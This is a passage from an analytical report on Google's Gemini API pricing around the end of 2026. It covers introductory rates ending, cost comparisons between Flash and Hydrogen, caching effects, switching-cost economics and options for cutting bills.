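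The three explanations can all be true. Chinese competition best explains why OpenAI cut Luna's price so deeply in July, and cheaper serving helps explain why the low prices lasted. Google's offer looks more like a promotion than the other price cuts do, but there is no evidence that Google was losing money on it.

### Usage after the offer

No published usage data isolates the effect of Google's price. The best available series comes from Vercel, whose gateway connects software to models from many companies. By October the average cost per token on the gateway had fallen to 43.3% of its April level, according to figures Woolf cites, while total spending had risen. He thinks models were improving faster than they were getting cheaper, so customers found more work for them.

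The average falls when a provider cuts its prices, when customers switch to cheaper models, or when they use caching more. Google's offer can't account for much of the fall by itself, because its newest Flash model cost more per token in October than in April.

OpenRouter ranks models by tokens used, but its customers can easily switch models, so they probably respond more to price than companies with Google Cloud contracts do. Woolf describes OpenRouter as the place people now go for models with downloadable weights, which makes it a poor guide to Gemini's customers.

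Even a complete count of 3.7 Flash tokens would be hard to interpret, because the discount came with a better model that used more tokens per task. Token usage could have jumped without any new customers or tasks.

A fairer test would compare the change in the number of tasks customers ran on 3.6 and 3.7 Flash combined after 13 August with the change on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which got no discount. Google has the records for this comparison but has not published one.

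## The end of introductory prices, December 2026 and January 2027

On 6 December 2026, less than four weeks before the introductory price was due to end, Google Cloud's price list still showed Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash rising from $0.75/$3.75 to $1.50/$7.50 on 1 January. Since 8 October, Google has sent Gemini API requests for 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash, so only Google Cloud customers can still choose the older model. For everyone else, the January increase applies only to 3.8 Flash.

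The plan could still change at a late stage. Anthropic cancelled its planned price increase for Claude Sonnet 5 three weeks before it was due. But Google let another pair of introductory prices expire on schedule a few days ago.

### The doubling of Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 1 October and opened it to API developers on 13 October. Gemini 4 Carbon, a stronger model built on Argon, followed on 29 October and reached the API on 10 November. Both cost $2/$10 until 30 November. On 1 December Google doubled the price to $4/$20 (Faisal, 2026, *Google Doubles Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon Prices as Introductory Rates End*). The batch, flex, priority and cached rates doubled on the same day, and Google plans to raise Flash's rates in the same way.

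Google had announced the increase weeks earlier, on its price page and in Carbon's API announcement. It didn't give an hour or a time zone for the change, according to EconoTimes' *Google Sets Gemini 4 Carbon API Rates at $4 and $20* (2026). The notice for Flash also gives only dates. Since a batch job can take 24 hours, a business that wants December rates for a large job would be wise to submit it before December 31.

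The table shows current prices for the Gemini 4 models and 3.8 Flash. The example is the uncached help-desk call, with 20,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens.

| Model | On the API since | Input/output price | Cached input | Example call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October | $4/$20 | $0.20 | $0.12 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | $4/$20 | $0.20 | $0.12 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 18 November | $3/$15 | $0.15 | $0.09 |
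| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 12 November | $1.50/$7.50 | $0.075 | $0.045 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, until 31 December | 2 September | $0.75/$3.75 | $0.075 | $0.0225 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, from 1 January | | $1.50/$7.50 | $0.15 | $0.045 |

Argon and Carbon cost the same per token, but Google says Carbon uses more tokens, so its bills will usually be higher.

Google seems to plan its range around the regular prices. When it launched Neon as a lower-cost model on 18 November, Neon was 50% more expensive than Argon and Carbon. It became cheaper only when their prices doubled 13 days later. Similarly, Hydrogen is newer than Flash and now costs twice as much, but only until the end of the year. If Google extended the Flash offer, Flash would keep undercutting Hydrogen.

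Google might extend Flash's introductory price because Flash faces cheaper rivals than the flagships do. Faisal pointed out that Argon and Carbon, at $4/$20, cost the same per token as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. At the January price, the example call will cost 15 times as much on Flash as on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna at its September price. Even so, a business has more reason to expect the increase than an extension.

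### Choosing between Flash and Hydrogen

From January, Hydrogen and 3.8 Flash will have the same input and output prices on the standard, batch, flex and priority tiers. Cached input will still cost 5% of the input price on Hydrogen and 10% on Flash, a noticeable difference for agents. The table shows the cost of the 40-call help-desk run at three levels of caching, assuming both models use the same number of tokens.

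| Share of input from the cache | 3.8 Flash, December | 3.8 Flash, January | Hydrogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.56 | $3.12 | $3.12 |
| 66% | $0.69 | $1.37 | $1.28 |
| 96% (all repeated input) | $0.30 | $0.59 | $0.45 |

With full caching, Hydrogen costs about 50% more than Flash in December and 24% less in January.

That advantage may shrink on 12 January, when Google starts charging for cache writes (storing new input for later reuse). The rate on Hydrogen will be $1.875 per million tokens, 25% more than the ordinary input price. The layout of the price list suggests this rate replaces the ordinary price. If it applies to all new input, the fully cached run will cost $0.49 on Hydrogen, still less than on Flash. The run with 66% caching will cost $1.53, more than Flash's $1.37 unless Google charges for cache writes on Flash too.

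Hydrogen also supports only automatic caching. A developer who creates caches manually on Flash to guarantee the discount would lose that option by switching.

#### Capability and token use

Google reports that Hydrogen scored 57% on Terminal-Bench 4.1, a test of hard coding tasks, compared with 18.2% for 3.8 Flash (Digital Matters, *Gemini 4 Hydrogen Is Generally Available*, 2026). Google also says Hydrogen fabricates less than a fifth as many claims.

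A gap that wide matters more than the discount. If both models used the same tokens as in the uncached 40-call run, an accepted task would cost:

- 3.8 Flash, December: $1.56 ÷ 0.182 = $8.57
- 3.8 Flash, January: $3.12 ÷ 0.182 = $17.14
- Hydrogen: $3.12 ÷ 0.57 = $5.47

On tasks this hard, Hydrogen costs less per accepted task than Flash, even while Flash is half price. Hydrogen would cost more only if it used over 57% more tokens than Flash in December, or over three times as many in January. On work that both models nearly always get right, Flash costs half as much as Hydrogen until 31 December.

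The difference in general ability looks smaller. Google reports that Hydrogen scores 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index at the high thinking level, one point above Argon, and 54 at a new level called xhigh. Artificial Analysis gave 3.8 Flash 47 at the high level in September. It revises the index often, so the four-point gap between Hydrogen and 3.8 Flash is only a rough guide.

Token use is harder to judge. Google says Hydrogen finishes tasks 2.5 times faster than 3.8 Flash at its default setting. But a model can be faster because it writes fewer tokens or because it writes them more quickly, and only writing fewer tokens lowers the bill. TrustList's *Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (2026) concludes that a team can find out which model needs fewer tokens for its work only by running its own tests.

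Anyone running that test should set the thinking level explicitly. The default is medium on 3.8 Flash and high on Hydrogen, so an application that never set a level will move from medium to high when it switches models. Firerun's *Gemini 4 Hydrogen Reaches Firebase AI Logic and Rejects Old Settings* (2026) notes that this causes slower replies and a larger bill but no error message. On 3.8 Flash, going from medium to high raised the average cost of a benchmark task by 41%.

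A business can reasonably keep using Flash in December for tasks Flash already does well, and try Hydrogen on the tasks Flash fails. Flash's price advantage disappears in January, so it will then need to use clearly fewer tokens to remain the better choice. Google Cloud customers who still use 3.7 Flash have a stronger reason to stay with it, because at medium thinking it cost 37% less per benchmark task than 3.8 Flash. Google Cloud labels Hydrogen a "short-term availability" model, which suggests it may not be on sale there for long.

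### Whether a temporary price wins lasting customers

TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, argues that the Flash offer is more a subsidy for adoption than a discount. Developers consider price when they decide how many steps an agent may take, how often it may retry and how much of its work to check. They rarely redesign a working agent because the price has changed. An agent designed in the autumn around an input price of $0.75 would therefore still be running in January at $1.50.

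Economists have a well-developed theory of introductory pricing. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007) surveys research on markets where changing suppliers takes money, time or effort. A supplier in such a market can charge its existing customers more than a rival would, up to the point where leaving becomes worthwhile, so suppliers compete for new customers with low opening prices. Farrell and Klemperer call this pattern "bargains-then-ripoffs". Customers don't necessarily lose overall, since the early bargain can make up for some or all of the later overcharge.

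For an AI agent, the main switching cost is the work of adapting and retesting it. Suppose this costs *S* once, the business runs the agent *N* times a month, and it expects to use the new model for *m* months. If a run costs *a* on the current model and *b* on an equally good alternative, switching pays when

(*a* − *b*) × *N* × *m* > *S*

The current provider can therefore charge up to *S* ÷ (*N* × *m*) more per run without losing the customer. This margin shrinks as the business runs its agent more often.

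The table applies this to the 40-call run with 66% caching, whose cost rises from $0.69 to $1.37 in January. It assumes that the business could find an equally good model at the December price, and that switching takes one developer two months and costs $20,000.

| Runs per month | Extra cost of staying, per month | Time to recover the cost of switching |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $690 | 29 months |
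| 10,000 | $6,900 | 3 months |
| 100,000 | $69,000 | 9 days |

On these assumptions, the smallest business stays and pays double, because no model is likely to remain current for 29 months. The largest has a strong reason to consider alternatives. The offer could therefore keep many small customers but do little to keep the few large ones that buy most of the tokens.

#### How hard it is to change models

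The $20,000 may be too high. Many developers can change models by editing one setting, and Google Cloud says that updating to a new Gemini version usually requires few changes to code or prompts. It still recommends thorough testing, because the exceptions are hard to predict. According to the *Gemini migration guide* on Google's developer forum, developers repeat their evaluations, check that the new model can handle their traffic, and revise prompts or retrain the model if its results are worse.

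All of that is for a move between Gemini models, where small differences can still stop an application from working. In Firebase AI Logic, Google's toolkit for adding AI to apps, a request to Hydrogen fails if it uses an older setting for the amount of thinking, and Hydrogen ignores the common settings for how varied its answers are. A move to another company's model may also require rewriting tool descriptions, learning new caching rules and getting approval from legal and security teams.

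Google weakens its hold on customers by replacing models so quickly. Lock-in works best when customers can leave a product alone for years, and few AI models last that long. Google rerouted API requests for 3.7 Flash after eight weeks, so a careful business had to retest its agent in October whether or not it wanted a new model. Once a team has built test cases and is running them on 3.8 Flash or Hydrogen, adding a rival model to the comparison takes little extra work.

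Many developers also have accounts with several providers. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) found that developers on OpenRouter took up new models quickly, with usage settling within weeks, and that applications commonly used several models at once. Some new models mainly took usage from rivals, while others mainly brought in new usage.

This is good evidence that some customers switch easily, but OpenRouter attracts those customers. An application can use several models even if it can't easily swap one for another. A company might use Claude for coding and Flash for sorting email, and still need weeks to move the email work to a different model. Fradkin took his results as a sign that models differ enough for providers to keep some pricing power.

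By January, Flash customers will have a more capable alternative, GPT-6.1 Sol, at about the same cost. Assuming equal token use, the fully cached 40-call run costs $0.60 on GPT-6.1 Sol at the prices OpenAI set in September, and will cost $0.59 on Flash. GPT-6.1 Sol has higher input and output prices, but its lower price for cached input offsets nearly all of the difference.

The second half of TinyFish's argument is more convincing. Cheap tokens may have encouraged businesses to automate more work, or to allow more steps and retries per task. A wasteful design is wasteful on any provider's model, so a business that only changes models still has part of the problem.

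### What a business can do before January

The simplest precaution is to budget at the January price. Google Cloud gives the discount as credits, so the charge before credits already reflects that price. Developers on the Gemini API should also check their spending caps, which Google introduced for individual projects in March. An application that takes exactly a month to reach its cap at December prices will reach it halfway through January.

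The table shows estimates of the January bill for a business that runs the 40-call agent 100,000 times a month on 3.8 Flash, with 66% of its input from the cache. The business now pays about $69,000 a month. Each row changes one thing.

| Choice | January bill | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | $137,000 | |
| Move half the runs to flex | $103,000 | Slow, and Google may drop requests |
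| Get all repeated input from the cache | $59,000 | Developer time |
| Lower thinking from medium to low | About $80,000 | Weaker results |
| Give a quarter of the cases to Flash-Lite | About $110,000 | More failures on harder cases |
| Switch to Hydrogen | $128,000, or up to $153,000 if the cache-write charge applies | Retesting |

#### Work that can wait

Work that moves from standard service to batch or flex in January will cost the same as it does now. Flex is the practical choice for agents, but Google's target is up to 15 minutes per call, so a 40-call run could take ten hours. That is acceptable for overnight reports but not for a customer waiting for a refund.

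One-off jobs are cheapest if run before the end of 2026. Until then, batch processing costs $0.375 per million input tokens and $1.875 per million output tokens, a quarter of January's standard price. Sorting a million support tickets, each with 1,000 tokens in and 100 out, would cost about $560 on batch in December. In January, the same job would cost $1,125 on batch or $2,250 at the standard rate.

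#### Caching and thinking

Better caching is the only change in the table that brings the January bill below the $69,000 the business pays now. Few businesses will reach full caching, but this one needs to get only about 92% of its input from the cache to keep its bill from rising.

A lower thinking level takes less work to set up. The $80,000 estimate assumes that the change saves the same proportion as it did in Artificial Analysis' tests, where it also lowered 3.8 Flash's index score by five points. A business should compare its cost per accepted task before and after the change.

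Since September, companies that process long videos have also been able to use some Flash models that request only the frames or transcripts they need instead of reading the entire video. Google says this uses up to 88% fewer tokens.

#### Sending easy work to a cheaper model

Google describes Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite as a cheap "subagent", meaning a model that handles smaller jobs for a main agent. At $0.30/$2.50, the example call costs 1.1 cents, compared with 4.5 cents on Flash in January. The table's estimate assumes Google charges a tenth of the input price for cached input on Flash-Lite.

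The saving depends on where the business divides the work. One model can't reuse another's cache, so handing over a single step late in a long run can cost more than it saves. The last call of the 40-call run sends 88,000 tokens, of which Flash has already processed 86,000:

- Flash in January, with caching: $0.0204
- Flash-Lite, with nothing cached: $0.0279

The cheaper model costs 37% more for that step. Flash-Lite is better suited to whole cases, such as simple questions about delivery dates, or small jobs that don't need the full record.

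Google also recommends dividing work between its larger models, with Carbon planning a hard problem and Hydrogen carrying out the edits and tests, according to Digital Matters. Google's *Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Orchestrator* introduced an option in the company's coding tool, Antigravity, that automatically pairs Hydrogen with another model.

#### Negotiating a lower price

Large customers may pay less than the list price. Google's *Gemini Developer API pricing* lists volume-based discounts and reserved capacity for enterprises. Google Cloud also sells Flexible Savings Plans, which give a discount to customers who commit to a certain level of spending.

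A commitment saves money only if the business uses enough of it. For example, with a 20% discount, a business that commits to $100,000 of usage at list prices pays $80,000 even if it doesn't use the full amount. It loses money if its usage falls below $80,000 at list prices. That can easily happen if it improves its caching after signing, so it should do the technical work first and then commit to the usage that remains. Moving to another provider would also reduce its usage. Because the plans cover spending across eligible Google Cloud products, they are less risky than a commitment to one Flash model would be.

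According to TrustList, Google is also testing an invitation-only "Contributor" tier for Hydrogen at $0.75/$3.75, the same as Flash's introductory price. In return, Google may use the customer's requests to improve its products, so a help desk that handles customers' addresses and complaints would probably have to turn the tier down.
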